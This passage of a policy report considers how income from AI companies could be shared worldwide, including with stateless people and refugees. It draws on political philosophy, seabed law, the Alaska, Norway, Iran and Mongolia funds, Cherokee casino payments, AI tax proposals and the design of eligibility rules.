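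Several critics reject the premise that states coerce only their own residents. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that countries cannot realistically refuse the rules of the World Trade Organization, so those rules are coercive too. Arash Abizadeh points out that states use force at their borders against people who have no vote in those states. His point is strongest for stateless people, because a Bolivian whom Spain turns away can go back to Bolivia, but a stateless person may have no country that must let her in.

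*Collective responsibility and the scope of justice* (2016) traces Nagel's view to the thesis that an inequality can be unjust only if some agent is responsible for it. The Rohingya's disadvantage meets this condition because Myanmar's government denied them citizenship and drove them out, but an AI company in San Francisco is not responsible for that.

Defenders of Nagel and Rawls can reply that stopping someone at a border is different from governing her whole economic life. A state that stops her may owe her a justification, or admission, without owing her an equal income. This is a good reply to the demand for an equal worldwide dividend, but a much weaker reply to the demand for a guaranteed minimum, because Rawls and Nagel both accept duties to people in desperate circumstances wherever they live.

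### The companies and the countries where they are based

AI companies can object that the models are theirs because they paid for the chips and staff, took the risk of failure and sell to willing customers. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the oil funds of Norway and Alaska hold income from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders, by contrast, would take a half share of companies that private investors own.

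Even the tradition that defends such property rights most strongly limits them. John Locke allowed people to take things from nature if they left "enough, and as good" for others. As Pogge reads Locke, people may lift this limit only if everyone ends up better off than anyone would be with it in place. Pogge argues that the present division of natural resources fails this test, because the poorest people own almost nothing and can barely live on what they earn.

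AI companies easily meet Locke's first condition with the knowledge they use, because copying a book leaves the original for others. Whether they meet the broader condition depends on how AI affects people who work for a living. If it made food and medicine much cheaper, even a refugee with no shares could gain. If it mostly lowered the wages of people who own nothing, and no government made up the loss, the defence would fail for those people first.

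The property claim is a stronger objection to taking half of a company than to taxing its profits, because governments routinely tax property owners. It does not apply to the Windfall Clause, which companies would sign voluntarily, because a company that owns its profits outright may promise them to stateless people.

The countries where AI companies are based have a rival claim. Their taxpayers paid for much of the research and education behind AI, and the companies depend on their courts and power grids. These countries can reasonably expect a return before anyone else is paid.

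*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) shows how much the sharing of AI income depends on governments. In a model based on the American economy, AI would have to be roughly five to seven times as productive as automation without AI, on tasks machines can do, to fund a transfer worth 11% of GDP. That assumes the public collects about 15% of the income from AI. If it collected a third, the central estimate would fall from 5.6 times to about 3.2. Better tax collection and public ownership can therefore substitute for a good deal of technical progress. Nayebi deliberately leaves open who should receive the money.

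Public investment is a sound reason for a country to keep a large part of the return, but it does not justify keeping everything or paying only citizens. A stateless farm worker who has paid taxes in Ohio for twenty years has contributed more to American research than a newborn citizen. A refugee in Bangladesh has contributed nothing to that research, so their claim must rest on need or common ownership. Both grounds allow the investing country to take the first and largest share, provided that some of the return funds a minimum for everyone in the world.

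### The law of the deep seabed

International law already treats one source of wealth as belonging to humanity. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, and its minerals, the common heritage of mankind. The convention created the International Seabed Authority to regulate mining there and share the proceeds.

Article 140, as reproduced in IMOA's *Article 136*, requires mining to benefit "mankind as a whole". It also requires particular consideration for developing states and for "peoples who have not attained full independence or other self-governing status". The article is a useful precedent because its mention of these peoples gives legal weight to the interests of people who have no state of their own.

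Article 140 covers a narrower group than it first appears to, because it refers only to self-governing status that the United Nations recognises under General Assembly resolution 1514, the 1960 declaration on ending colonial rule, and related resolutions. The UN's list of non-self-governing territories includes Western Sahara, so the Sahrawis have a good case for consideration. The Rohingya do not, because they are a persecuted minority rather than the people of a colony, and being stateless does not qualify anyone. Consideration is also less than a right to payment, and the article does not specify how money would reach a people without a government.

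The International Seabed Authority's work on a sharing formula has focused on states. Its *Development of rules, regulations and procedures on the equitable sharing* (2021) distinguishes two reasons for sharing. One is that humanity owns the seabed jointly, which would entitle everyone to a share. The other is to reduce inequality, which would entitle poorer states to more. The Authority reads Article 140 as combining the two, and its consultants compared three formulae for doing so.

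The version in a policy brief from the International Seabed Authority (2022) combines a state's population with its income per head relative to the average for all member states. A parameter sets how strongly the formula favours poorer states. For example, if a simple version multiplied population by the ratio of average income to the state's own income, a country with half the average income would receive four times as much as a country of the same size with twice the average.

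Under any formula that pays states according to population, how states count their populations matters to refugees. If Bangladesh's population includes everyone living there, each Rohingya refugee increases the payment to Bangladesh, but the formula wouldn't require Bangladesh to spend the extra money on the refugees. If the count leaves refugees out, no state receives anything on their behalf.

No formula is in force. The Authority's Finance Committee took up the question in 2018, and by 2021 it had decided it could not go further without guidance from the Assembly, where every member state has a seat. It had also begun to consider putting the money into a global fund for purposes such as ocean research and training, an idea that has become the proposed Common Heritage Fund.

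The committee discussed a consultant's framework for the fund in July 2026, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026). Members were still debating whether to distribute benefits directly or indirectly and whether to set conditions on how "recipient States" could use them. The 1971 UN report that first set out the options used "direct distribution" to mean payments to governments, so the term does not refer here to paying individuals.

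Later that month, Jamaica, Costa Rica, Brazil, Argentina and others asked the Authority's Council to consider alternatives to the fund, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 23 July 2026* (2026). The Council asked the committee to continue its work on sharing rules. The Authority's annual session then ended without agreement on mining rules, dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reported.

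There is also no money to share yet. When mining begins, its revenue must first cover the Authority's running costs, and part of it must go to developing countries whose mineral exports suffer from the competition. A study commissioned by Greenpeace International, which campaigns against seabed mining, found that states would receive extremely small sums even with six mines operating. The United States, which never joined the convention, has begun licensing mining outside the Authority, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

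AI would be harder to treat as common heritage than the seabed. States agreed on the seabed's status before anyone mined it commercially, whereas private investors already own the AI companies. Most of the leading companies are also based in the United States, which has not joined the seabed treaty.

The UN report of 1971 warned that dividing the first modest proceeds among all governments would give each very little, and suggested concentrating the money on urgent programmes until the total grew. A small AI fund could likewise start with very poor people whom payments through governments would miss.

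## What oil dividends and sovereign wealth funds can teach

Alaska has paid its residents an equal yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982, so it is the natural test for the AI dividends that Sanders, OpenAI and Yelizarova propose. Norway, Iran, Mongolia and the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in western North Carolina, have handled windfalls in other ways. The people who received regular payments mostly kept working, and Cherokee children did better at school, but several governments cut the payments or let them lose their value. AI income would be harder to collect than oil income, and its value would swing with share prices.

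### How Alaska's fund works

Large-scale oil production on Alaska's North Slope began in the 1970s. According to Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, legislators quickly spent an early windfall of nearly $900 million, and voters responded by creating the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976.

Alaska collects royalties, a share of the value of the oil that companies pump from its land. The state constitution requires at least 25% of mineral royalties to go to the fund, and a statute raises this to 50% for leases signed after 1979, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Understanding the Fund*. The royalties go into the fund's principal, which the constitution forbids the state to spend.

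The corporation invests the money in shares, bonds, property and other assets. Interest, rent, share dividends and profits from selling assets go into a separate earnings reserve that the legislature may spend. Increases in the price of assets the corporation still owns do not go into the reserve.

Since 2018 a statute has limited the legislature's annual draw from the reserve to 5% of the fund's average market value over the first five of the previous six years. For the budget year that began in July 2026, the average covered the five years to June 2025 and came to $79.9 billion, so the legislature could draw $4.0 billion. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026) reported that the fund had grown to $91.9 billion by June 2026. That higher value will not affect the limit until the following year.

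Averaging protects the budget when markets fall. If a steady fund lost a quarter of its value in one year, the five-year average would drop by only 5%, and the draw would not change until more than a year later.

The legislature then divides the draw between public services and the dividend. The draw supplies more than 55% of the state's general revenue, so schools and health care compete with the dividend for the same money. In 2025 each eligible Alaskan received $1,000. The payments cost $685.3 million, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). That was 18% of that year's $3.8 billion draw. The 2026 dividend was $1,200, including a $200 energy relief payment, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

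Very little of this money now comes straight from oil. In the year to June 2026, the fund received $535 million in royalties and paid out seven times as much. After fifty years of saving, it is a global investment fund, and the dividend no longer depends on how much oil Alaska pumps.

The split between the two accounts remains a weak point. The legislature is supposed to move money from the reserve to the principal each year to offset inflation, but in the year to June 2026 it did not move the estimated $1.5 billion. The reserve could also run short after several years of poor sales, even if the fund as a whole still had plenty of money. The corporation's trustees favour a constitutional amendment that would merge the accounts and cap the yearly draw.

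### How politics replaced Alaska's formula

Legislators set the first dividend, in 1982, at $1,000 because it was a round number. According to Commonwealth North's *Permanent fund has been permanent for 50 years* (2026), from 1983 to 2015 the state used a formula that took 21% of the fund's net income over the latest five years and gave half of that to residents. If the fund had $25 billion of net income over five years, 21% would be $5.25 billion. Half of that, shared among 674,000 people, would pay each about $3,900.

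In 2016, when Alaska was short of money after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the dividend appropriation, and each resident received $1,022. One serving and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment let the legislature commit the fund's income to dividends without a yearly appropriation, so the governor could not veto it. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017, holding that the dividend must go through the ordinary budget each year, according to Justia's summary of *Wielechowski v. Alaska*.

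The legislature has never settled which rule to use. Alaska Statutes' *Sec. 37.13.140. Income* (2018) contains both the old 21% formula and the newer limit on the total draw, which was then 5.25%. Lawmakers follow the limit but not the formula. Bohrer (2025), in *Alaskans get money every year from the state’s oil wealth fund*, reported that the formula would have paid about $3,800 per person in 2025, almost four times the actual dividend.

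The 2026 budget followed the same pattern. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed the full formula payment of about $3,650, which would have cost $2.4 billion and left a $1.5 billion deficit. The House voted for $1,500 and the Senate for $1,000, as Sabbatini reported in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget*. They agreed on $1,200, and the extra $200 was affordable because the Iran war had pushed up oil prices. The Juneau Empire had noted that lawmakers had approved larger dividends in election years since 2020, and 2026 was an election year.

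Lawmakers had good reasons to spend the money elsewhere, since paying the full formula amount would have meant cutting services or draining savings. But many of the more than 600,000 people who receive the dividend are voters, and recipients still lost most of what they were due under the formula. A government could more easily cut payments to stateless people, because they cannot vote against it. To protect their share, a fund would need to put the rule in a treaty, a constitution or a contract that a yearly budget could not override.

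### Norway, Iran and Mongolia

Norway collects oil income through a high tax on oil companies' profits, direct stakes in oil and gas fields, and its majority share of the oil company Equinor. The state's net oil income goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad. Under a rule from 2001, the government may spend roughly the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4% of the fund's value and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017.

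Money from Norway's fund goes into the national budget, so Norwegians receive it as health care, education, pensions and lower taxes rather than as cheques. With about $2 trillion in the fund and 5.6 million people, a 3% withdrawal would be worth about $10,700 per person, roughly ten times Alaska's dividend.

Paying oil fund money into the national budget works well in Norway because the country governs well and includes its residents in public services. A stateless child who lives legally in Oslo can attend a school that the fund helps to pay for. Putting AI money into Bangladesh's budget would do much less for a Rohingya child in a camp, because Bangladesh does not admit her to its ordinary schools.

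In December 2010, Iran raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which it had long sold far below cost, and began paying people cash to compensate. The government paid 455,000 rials a month for each person, then worth about $45, and more than 70 million people received it. The payments went to Iranian nationals, so Afghan refugees in Iran faced the higher prices without the compensation.

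Iran's higher energy prices brought in too little to cover the payments. The government also left the amount at 455,000 rials while inflation climbed above 30% a year. By late 2020 the monthly payment was worth less than $3 at the market exchange rate. Inflation reduced its value without politicians having to vote for a cut, whereas each reduction in Alaska's dividend took a public decision.

A fund that paid refugees a fixed sum in local currency would run the same risk. It could avoid this by setting the payment as a share of its value or by raising the payment in line with local prices.

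Mongolia promised its citizens mining money before it had earned it. In the 2008 election campaign, the two main parties competed to offer every citizen a large cash payment from future mining. A new Human Development Fund began paying in 2010 and soon settled on 21,000 tugriks a month, about $16. But the country's largest copper and gold mine, Oyu Tolgoi, did not start exporting until 2013. The government covered the gap partly with an advance payment for coal. It ended the universal payments in 2012 but still had to deliver the coal.

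An AI dividend could go wrong in the same way, because investors value AI companies for profits they expect later. If politicians promised everyone $1,000 a year based on those valuations and the profits came late, the government would have to borrow or break the promise. A safer fund would set a percentage to pay out and wait until the money arrived to set the dollar amount.

### What regular payments did for recipients

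Economists often worry that people who receive unearned money will work less. This is hard to test in Alaska because almost everyone there receives the dividend, leaving no one in the state to compare them with. Jones and Marinescu therefore built a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota that matched Alaska's employment rate from 1977 to 1981 and came close on age, education and industry. They then compared it with the real Alaska from 1982 to 2014.

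To see whether chance could explain a gap, the study ran the same comparison 1,836 times, covering every state and many starting years. Alaska's employment rate was 0.1 percentage points above that of its synthetic twin, and 94% of the comparisons produced a larger gap. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0 points below the twin's rate to 3.3 points above it. The dividend therefore did not cause a collapse in employment, but the study cannot rule out a modest fall.

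The share of the population working part-time did rise, by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, and only 2% of the comparisons produced a gap as large. Married women accounted for much of the rise. Some people probably moved from full-time to part-time jobs, though others may have entered the workforce part-time.

Jones and Marinescu think local spending explains why employment held up. Studies of Swedish lottery winners imply that the dividend alone should have cut employment by about 1.7 points. But Alaskans spend much of the money in Alaska, and research on local spending suggests this should have added about 1.0 point. An earlier study by Feinberg and Kuehn compared Alaskans with one another and found that larger dividends reduced working hours. That comparison cannot detect a boost to the whole state's economy, so the two results are compatible.

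The evidence still comes from one unusual state, Alaska, which was in an oil boom and had recently abolished its income tax, so the dividend was not the only change. The local spending effect may also be weaker in a refugee camp where residents are legally barred from most jobs, because shopkeepers have less freedom to hire.

Iran's payment was much larger relative to income, initially worth more than a quarter of the median household's income. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei used surveys that followed the same households before and after the payments began. They found no general fall in work, though people in their twenties, many of whom had only weak ties to a job, did work less. Some service workers worked longer hours, perhaps because the money let them expand a small business. The study covers the period before inflation had destroyed most of the payment's value,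 so it tests the effect of a substantial income.

The Cherokee payments are closer in size to a basic income, and researchers have followed the children for decades. The Eastern Band opened a casino in 1996 and has since paid about half of the profits to its members in equal shares, twice a year. Members qualify whether or not they work or live on the reservation. The tribe holds children's shares in trust until they finish high school or turn 21.

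A study of 1,420 children in western North Carolina, about 350 of them American Indian, began in 1993, when the children were 9, 11 and 13. The casino opened partway through the study. American Indian families with children in the youngest group received payments for six years before the children turned 18, while those with children in the oldest group received them for only two. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2008) compared the age groups and used children whose families received nothing to account for changes that affected everyone in the area.

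Among the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year gave children about one more year of education by age 21 and made them 22% less likely to have committed a minor crime at 16 or 17. Parents did not work less. *How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018), a later analysis, found that children's emotional and behavioural health also improved, most of all among those who had started with the most severe problems. Parents' mental health and their relationships with each other and with their children improved too, which suggests that the money helped partly by reducing stress at home.

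The gains lasted into adulthood. *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning* (Copeland, Tong and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews with 1,266 of the participants at age 25 or 30. After adjusting for childhood differences, those whose families had received payments reported about a third as many anxiety symptoms and about half as many depression symptoms as the others. They were also healthier and more financially secure. The two groups did not clearly differ in alcohol problems or social relationships.

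The main weakness is that all the recipients were American Indian and the comparison group was not, so other changes for the tribe, such as the community spending funded by the other half of its casino profits, could explain part of the gap. Akee and colleagues say in the 2008 paper that large new programmes did not begin until 2001 or 2002, when the children were already adults. Copeland and colleagues also found larger gains where families had received payments for longer or had two eligible parents instead of one. Both points make it more likely that the money itself helped.

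Other evidence on casinos is less favourable. Akee and colleagues discuss a study by Evans and Kim, which used census data for many reservations and found that casinos raised high school dropout rates and reduced college enrolment. The census does not follow individuals, so an influx of workers with less schooling after a casino opened could explain this result. But casinos brought more than cash, and one tribe's experience may not hold elsewhere.

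The Cherokee results provide little evidence about the effects of a very small payment. The average American Indian family in the study had an income of roughly $15,000 to $20,000 before the casino opened, and a household with two eligible parents then received at least $10,000 a year. An equal global split of Sanders's payout would give each person $43 a year, or $215 for a Rohingya family of five. That would help with food and clothes but would not transform the family's finances as the casino money did.

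### Why AI income is harder to share than oil income

Alaska and Norway controlled their oil from the start, and a company that disliked Alaska's royalties could leave but could not take the oil with it. An AI company, by contrast, can own its models through a subsidiary in one country, run them in a second and sell to customers in a third. Private investors already own the company, so a government that wants a share has to tax it, buy a stake or persuade it to donate.

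How much this mobility matters depends on which part of the AI business makes the profit. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country, such as Britain, that imports AI. In the model, the lasting profit leaves the country as a licence fee paid to the foreign owner of the AI's intellectual property. Taxes on company profits, robots or computing power largely miss this profit, but a tax on domestic AI sales or a withholding tax on the licence fee reaches it. Wossnig presents these results as dependent on the model's assumptions, including that AI profits stay at about an eighth of output.

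In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect that once AI can do all essential work, software will be plentiful but the chips and robots it runs on will be scarce. The owners of those machines would then receive a growing share of all income, approaching the whole of it. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour giving everyone capital, or paying a basic income out of taxes on capital.

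If Growiec and colleagues are right, AI will become more like oil, because data centres are fixed in place and governments can tax them there. If Wossnig is right, poorer countries will struggle to collect anything unless they tax sales. In either case, a country like Bangladesh, with few data centres and no leading AI company, would have much less to tax than the United States.

AI income may also be shorter-lived than oil income. An oil field can produce for decades, but a leading AI model can fall behind within months, and competition may then eliminate its profit. Alaska saved part of its oil money because the oil would run out, and the case for saving early AI profits is at least as strong.

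### Shares, taxes and pledges

A fund that holds shares can lose value in a crash. In 2022 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by about 33%, and the PHLX Semiconductor index, which tracks chipmakers, fell by about 36%.

If Sanders's $7 trillion fund lost a quarter of its value, it would be worth $5.25 trillion, and a 5% payout would be $262.5 billion. The yearly payment would drop from about $1,020 to $765 for each of 343 million US residents, or from $43 to $32 if the fund paid everyone alive. Averaging over five years would soften the fall, but a new fund has no earlier years to average.

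Under Sanders's bill, the fund would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any fall in value, and people who had come to rely on its payments would be hurt. According to the U.S. Senate summary of the bill, the companies would bear any losses and the federal government would not. This is true in that the government would lose no money it had invested, since it would receive the shares as a tax.

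Alaska and Norway deal with this risk by spreading their money across thousands of investments outside the oil business. Sanders's fund would keep its AI shares, partly so the commission could use their votes to influence the companies. That would be like Alaska putting its savings into the companies drilling on the North Slope. Selling AI shares to buy others would make the fund safer, but it would lose votes. A fund that held half of every AI company also could not sell quickly without driving down the price.

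Sanders's fund would also find it harder to raise cash than Alaska's, which can sell assets that have gained value to fund its draw. Sanders's fund would have to rely mainly on company dividends. If the companies paid out 1% of their market value each year, the fund would receive $70 billion annually, which is about $200 per US resident or less than $9 per person worldwide.

Giving people shares instead would not be safer. Yelizarova describes how Russia handed out vouchers for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union fell. Many people needed money at once and sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, which helped create the oligarchs. Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme, helped by a public education campaign and a more stable economy. A refugee with no savings and no bank account would be under even more pressure to sell. Payments from a common fund would protect her better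 because she could not sell her future payments.

Taxes on sales raise money sooner than shares do. Wossnig lists several American proposals from 2026, including the investor Mark Cuban's proposal to charge for each token, the small unit of text that AI models process. Critics reply that companies define their own tokens and could change the count, and that token prices have been falling so fast that any fixed charge would soon be far too high. A tax on revenue avoids both problems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a 3% levy on revenue from model use.

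If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, a 3% levy on it would raise $1.5 billion from that company alone, whether or not it made a profit. That would be enough to pay 4.5 million stateless people $43 each almost eight times over. Revenue can fall too, but it usually moves less than share prices. As with any national tax, the difficulty is persuading the government that collects it to send some of the money abroad.

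Companies can pledge money to people in other countries without any government's agreement, but the money arrives late. Under the example rates in the Windfall Clause, a company today would owe the $190 million needed for the 4.5 million payments only once its yearly profits reached about $139 billion.

The best way to start a global fund soon would be to finance its minimum payment from a sales levy, if at least one government agreed to share some of the revenue. Company shares could then increase the payment in good years. Pledges are worth collecting because they cost companies little to sign, but the fund's managers should not rely on them for next year's payments.

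### What it would cost to include stateless people

Adding a few million people to a very large fund costs little, even if they receive as much as Americans. If Sanders's target of $350 billion a year were met, each US resident would receive $1,020. The table compares that amount with an equal share for everyone alive. All the figures are illustrative and exclude the cost of finding people and delivering the money.

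| Group added | People | Cost at $43 each | Cost at $1,020 each | Cost at $1,020 as a share of the $350 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless people in UNHCR's count | 4.5 million | $190 million | $4.6 billion | 1.3% |
| Stateless people on the higher estimate | 15 million | $645 million | $15.3 billion | 4.4% |
| The higher estimate plus all refugees, ignoring overlap | 56.6 million | $2.4 billion | $57.7 billion | 16.5% |

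If the fund kept its total at $350 billion and divided it among US residents and the 4.5 million stateless people, everyone would receive about $1,007, and each American would lose about $13 a year. With 15 million stateless people, the loss would be about $43, and adding all the refugees would raise it to about $145.

These totals are small because few people are stateless, so they do not show that a fund could pay everyone this much. Paying $1,020 to each of the world's poorest 800 million people would cost $816 billion, more than twice what Sanders hopes to pay out in total.

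Paying the American amount of $1,020 to stateless people alone would also be hard to defend. In Bangladesh, that is more than a third of the average yearly income per person. A Rohingya family of five would receive $5,100 while a poor Bangladeshi family outside the camp received nothing. The neighbours would have a fair complaint, and Bangladesh would have another reason to want the refugees gone. An equal global share avoids this because the neighbours would receive it too. If the fund could not yet afford to pay everyone, it could start with the poorest households inside and outside the camp and pay them the same amount.

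## Deciding who is eligible

A fund that pays poor households inside and outside a refugee camp still needs a rule for who belongs. A careless rule can exclude a stateless person as effectively as a hostile official can. A good rule must also withstand pressure from members, who gain when the fund removes other people, and from officials collecting money on others' behalf, who gain when it adds names.

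### Five membership rules

A fund can pay people based on their nationality, where they live, where they were born or whether their names are on a list, or it can pay everyone alive. The table shows how each rule treats five people whom it might miss or count twice.

| Rule | Child born in a camp | Person with two nationalities | Prisoner | Migrant without papers | Person stripped of citizenship |
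|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | No, if no state accepts her | Yes, perhaps twice | Yes | Only if the home country pays citizens abroad | No |
| Residence | Only if the host state counts the camp | Yes, once | Yes, unless the rule bars prisoners | Only if the rule ignores immigration status | Yes, unless the state deports her or requires legal status |
| Birthplace | Yes, if someone recorded the birth | Yes, once | Yes | Yes, from the country of birth | Only if she was born there |
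| Enrolment on a list | If the list's keeper adds her | Once on each list | If the keeper allows it | If the keeper allows it | Until the keeper removes her |
| Being a living person | Yes | Yes, once | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A nationality rule is the easiest for most governments to run, because they already keep records of their citizens. But it lets the government that pays decide whom it has to pay. Iran's cash payments left out Afghan refugees because households enrolled with national identity numbers, which the refugees did not have. Including roughly a million registered refugees without raising total spending would have cut each person's monthly payment of $45 by about 60 cents.

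A government can weaken a residence rule by excluding people who live in camps or by adding conditions. Alaska denies its dividend to anyone sentenced or imprisoned for a felony during the qualifying year, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Eligibility Requirements*. A child applicant needs an eligible adult as a sponsor, according to the division's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so a child can miss out because of a parent's status.

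Barring prisoners from a global fund would be dangerous, because a government could disqualify its opponents by jailing them. If the dividend is each person's share of something everyone owns, imprisoning someone is no more reason to cancel their dividend than to empty their bank account. If the fund could not pay prisoners safely, it could hold their money until release.

Assigning people to their country of birth would protect those who later lose their citizenship, because a birthplace can't change. But it would split refugee families between countries' shares. A Rohingya girl born in Bangladesh would be counted in Bangladesh's share, while her mother, born in Myanmar, would have to collect from the government that drove her out.

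A list can include anyone, regardless of their legal status, but whoever keeps it has great power over them. People can also lose legal claims by enrolling. *Kuwait's Bidun in the Face of Climate Change are Invisible, yet Exposed* (Freer, 2026) describes how stateless people in Kuwait who accept a government identity card formally give up any claim to citizenship. A fund should state in its rules that enrolling does not affect a person's claim to a nationality or to asylum.

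Paying every living person is the only rule that covers all five people. In practice, it also needs a list and a check that each person enrols only once. But it gives the list's keeper only two reasons to remove a name, death or duplicate enrolment. That makes it the best rule for a global fund.

### What members gain by removing others

Suppose a fund divides a fixed sum F equally among N members, so that each receives F/N. If it removes k members, the others receive F/(N − k) each. The gain for each remaining member is:

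F/(N − k) − F/N = kF/(N(N − k))

If $1 billion is shared equally among 1 million people, each receives $1,000. Removing 50,000 of them raises the payment to about $1,053, because the $50 million they would have received is divided among the other 950,000.

Few people would campaign to exclude a group from a fund for the whole world, because each remaining recipient would gain almost nothing. Removing all 1.8 million Rohingya from a fund that paid everyone $43 a year would cost them about $77 million a year and add about one cent to each remaining share.

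The incentive to exclude people returns if the fund gives each country a fixed sum and lets its government divide the money. Bangladesh has about 175 million people, including 1.2 million Rohingya refugees, so its share would be about $7.5 billion. Leaving the refugees out would free about $52 million, or only 30 cents for each other resident. Officials might want the $52 million even if voters did not care about the 30 cents.

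By the same formula, if a fund's income drops by a tenth, removing a tenth of the members keeps everyone else's payment the same. Pressure to remove people is therefore most likely after a bad year.

A fund could put a removed person's share into a reserve instead of dividing it among the remaining members, so that they would gain nothing from the removal. Each of them would still receive F/N, and the money would be available if the removed person won an appeal. The rule would need protection from politicians, who might otherwise vote to spend the reserve.

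### Casino payments and tribal membership

Native American tribes in the United States are a useful test because they govern themselves, decide their own membership and, in some cases, share casino profits equally among members. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2011) reported that some small tribes paid each member $15,000 a month or more. If a tribe of 1,000 paid each member $15,000 a month, then removed 50 people and split the same total among the rest, each remaining member would gain about $9,500 a year.

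Removing a member is called disenrolment. *Dismembered*, by Wilkins and Wilkins, reports that nearly eighty Native nations in at least twenty states have ended the rights of some of their members. *An Essay on the Modern Dynamics of Tribal Disenrollment* (2014), by Galanda Broadman, a law firm that represents tribes and their members, estimated that more than 11,000 people had been disenrolled.

Galanda and Dreveskracht (2015), in *Curing the Tribal Disenrollment Epidemic*, call casino payments the chief cause of the increase in disenrollment. They also trace the practice to earlier federal policies meant to assimilate Native Americans and dissolve their tribes.

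Wilkins, in *Disenrollment expanding across Indian Country*, lists fraud, errors in documents, crime and too little tribal ancestry among the usual reasons tribal governments give for removing members. People who lose their membership often reply that these are pretexts for getting rid of critics. Money could also be behind some of these disputes, because control of a tribe is worth more when the tribe owns a profitable casino.

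The timing of some removals fits the formula. Tulalip News' *Tribal Membership Revocations* covers three tribes that paid members from casino income and apparently began removing people soon after that income fell: the Pala Band and the Picayune Rancheria in California, and the Nooksack Tribe in Washington. But the article covers these tribes because their removals had received the most attention, so it leaves out any tribes that lost income and kept all their members. Such tribes would be evidence against a link between falling income and removals.

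The economist Anna Malinovskaya tested the link more systematically. Comparing tribes with and without casinos could mislead, because a tribe with fierce internal politics might be more likely both to open a casino and to remove members. She therefore used geography to predict which tribes would have casinos. Her factors included how close a reservation was to a city, a major highway or a state without casinos.

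Malinovskaya found that running a casino made a disenrolment episode much more likely. Turtle Talk's *New Scholarship Shows Tribes with Gaming Operations are 30% More Likely to* (2021) puts the increase at 30%. Malinovskaya's method assumes that location affects disenrolment only through casinos. That might be wrong, because members who live near a city may be more likely to marry outside the tribe, and their children may then fail an ancestry test.

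The study also measured the effect of casinos rather than payments, because Malinovskaya found no similar way to predict which tribes would pay members. Geography was a weak predictor of casinos across the full sample of 327 tribes. The research therefore links disenrolment to casinos. Payments are a likely reason, but nobody has isolated their effect.

*American Indian Casinos and Native American Self-Identification* (Antman and Duncan, 2023) reports that people with American Indian ancestors became more likely to identify as Native American when states allowed tribes to open casinos. Identifying as Native American on a survey is different from joining a tribe, but the finding suggests that valuable membership attracts new claimants and gives existing members a reason to refuse them.

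### Newcomers and non-citizens in Alaska

Alaska first planned to pay long-term residents more. Under a 1980 law, each adult would receive $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959, up to $1,050. The Zobels, a couple who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued.

The state's lawyers argued that each share would shrink as the population grew, so residents who expected to split the income equally with many newcomers would press for quick returns from risky investments. They also argued that larger payments would encourage people to stay and reward them for past contributions.

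The Supreme Court struck down the law by eight votes to one in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). It held that paying people more for past years of residence could not encourage anyone to stay or to invest carefully. It also held that rewarding past contributions was not a legitimate purpose, because a state could use the same reasoning to set taxes or university fees by length of residence. The court quoted a legislator who said that Alaska could not have built its oil pipeline without newcomers.

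The court did not decide whether Alaska could pay more for each future year of residence. The ruling binds only American states, and it does not help people whom the state does not accept as residents, because everyone the court compared was a genuine resident. But its reasoning applies to any host state considering giving refugees a smaller dividend until they have lived there for decades.

Alaska has paid an equal dividend since 1982, but it excludes some people who live there. Applicants must have been residents for the whole of the previous calendar year (Justia, *2024 Alaska Statutes*, 2024). They must also be US citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *Immigration*).

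Living and working in Alaska legally is not enough to qualify for the state's dividend. One applicant for the 2025 dividend had a work permit and humanitarian parole, which is temporary permission to be in the country. In its appeal decision, the State of Alaska accepted that he had contributed to the economy but held that his lawful presence did not make him eligible. The state also recorded that its dividend office refused a family granted asylum in February 2025, because the rules required them to have that status before January 2024.

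A stateless person can receive Alaska's dividend if the United States has accepted her as a refugee, but not if the government has ordered her to leave and no country will take her. The person ordered to leave needs the money more and may have lived in Alaska longer. A national AI dividend that copied Alaska's rule would exclude her too.

Griffin (2012), in *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend and Membership in the State's Political Community*, attributes the many legal disputes over eligibility partly to the dividend's symbolic importance to Alaskans, which suggests that even a modest payment can become a sign of membership in a community.

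### Kuwait's shrinking list of citizens

Kuwait shares much of its oil wealth through citizenship. Citizens receive health care, education, government jobs, subsidised housing and food rations, according to The National's *Kuwait's mass citizenship revocations explained*. Only about 1.5 million of the country's roughly 5 million residents are citizens.

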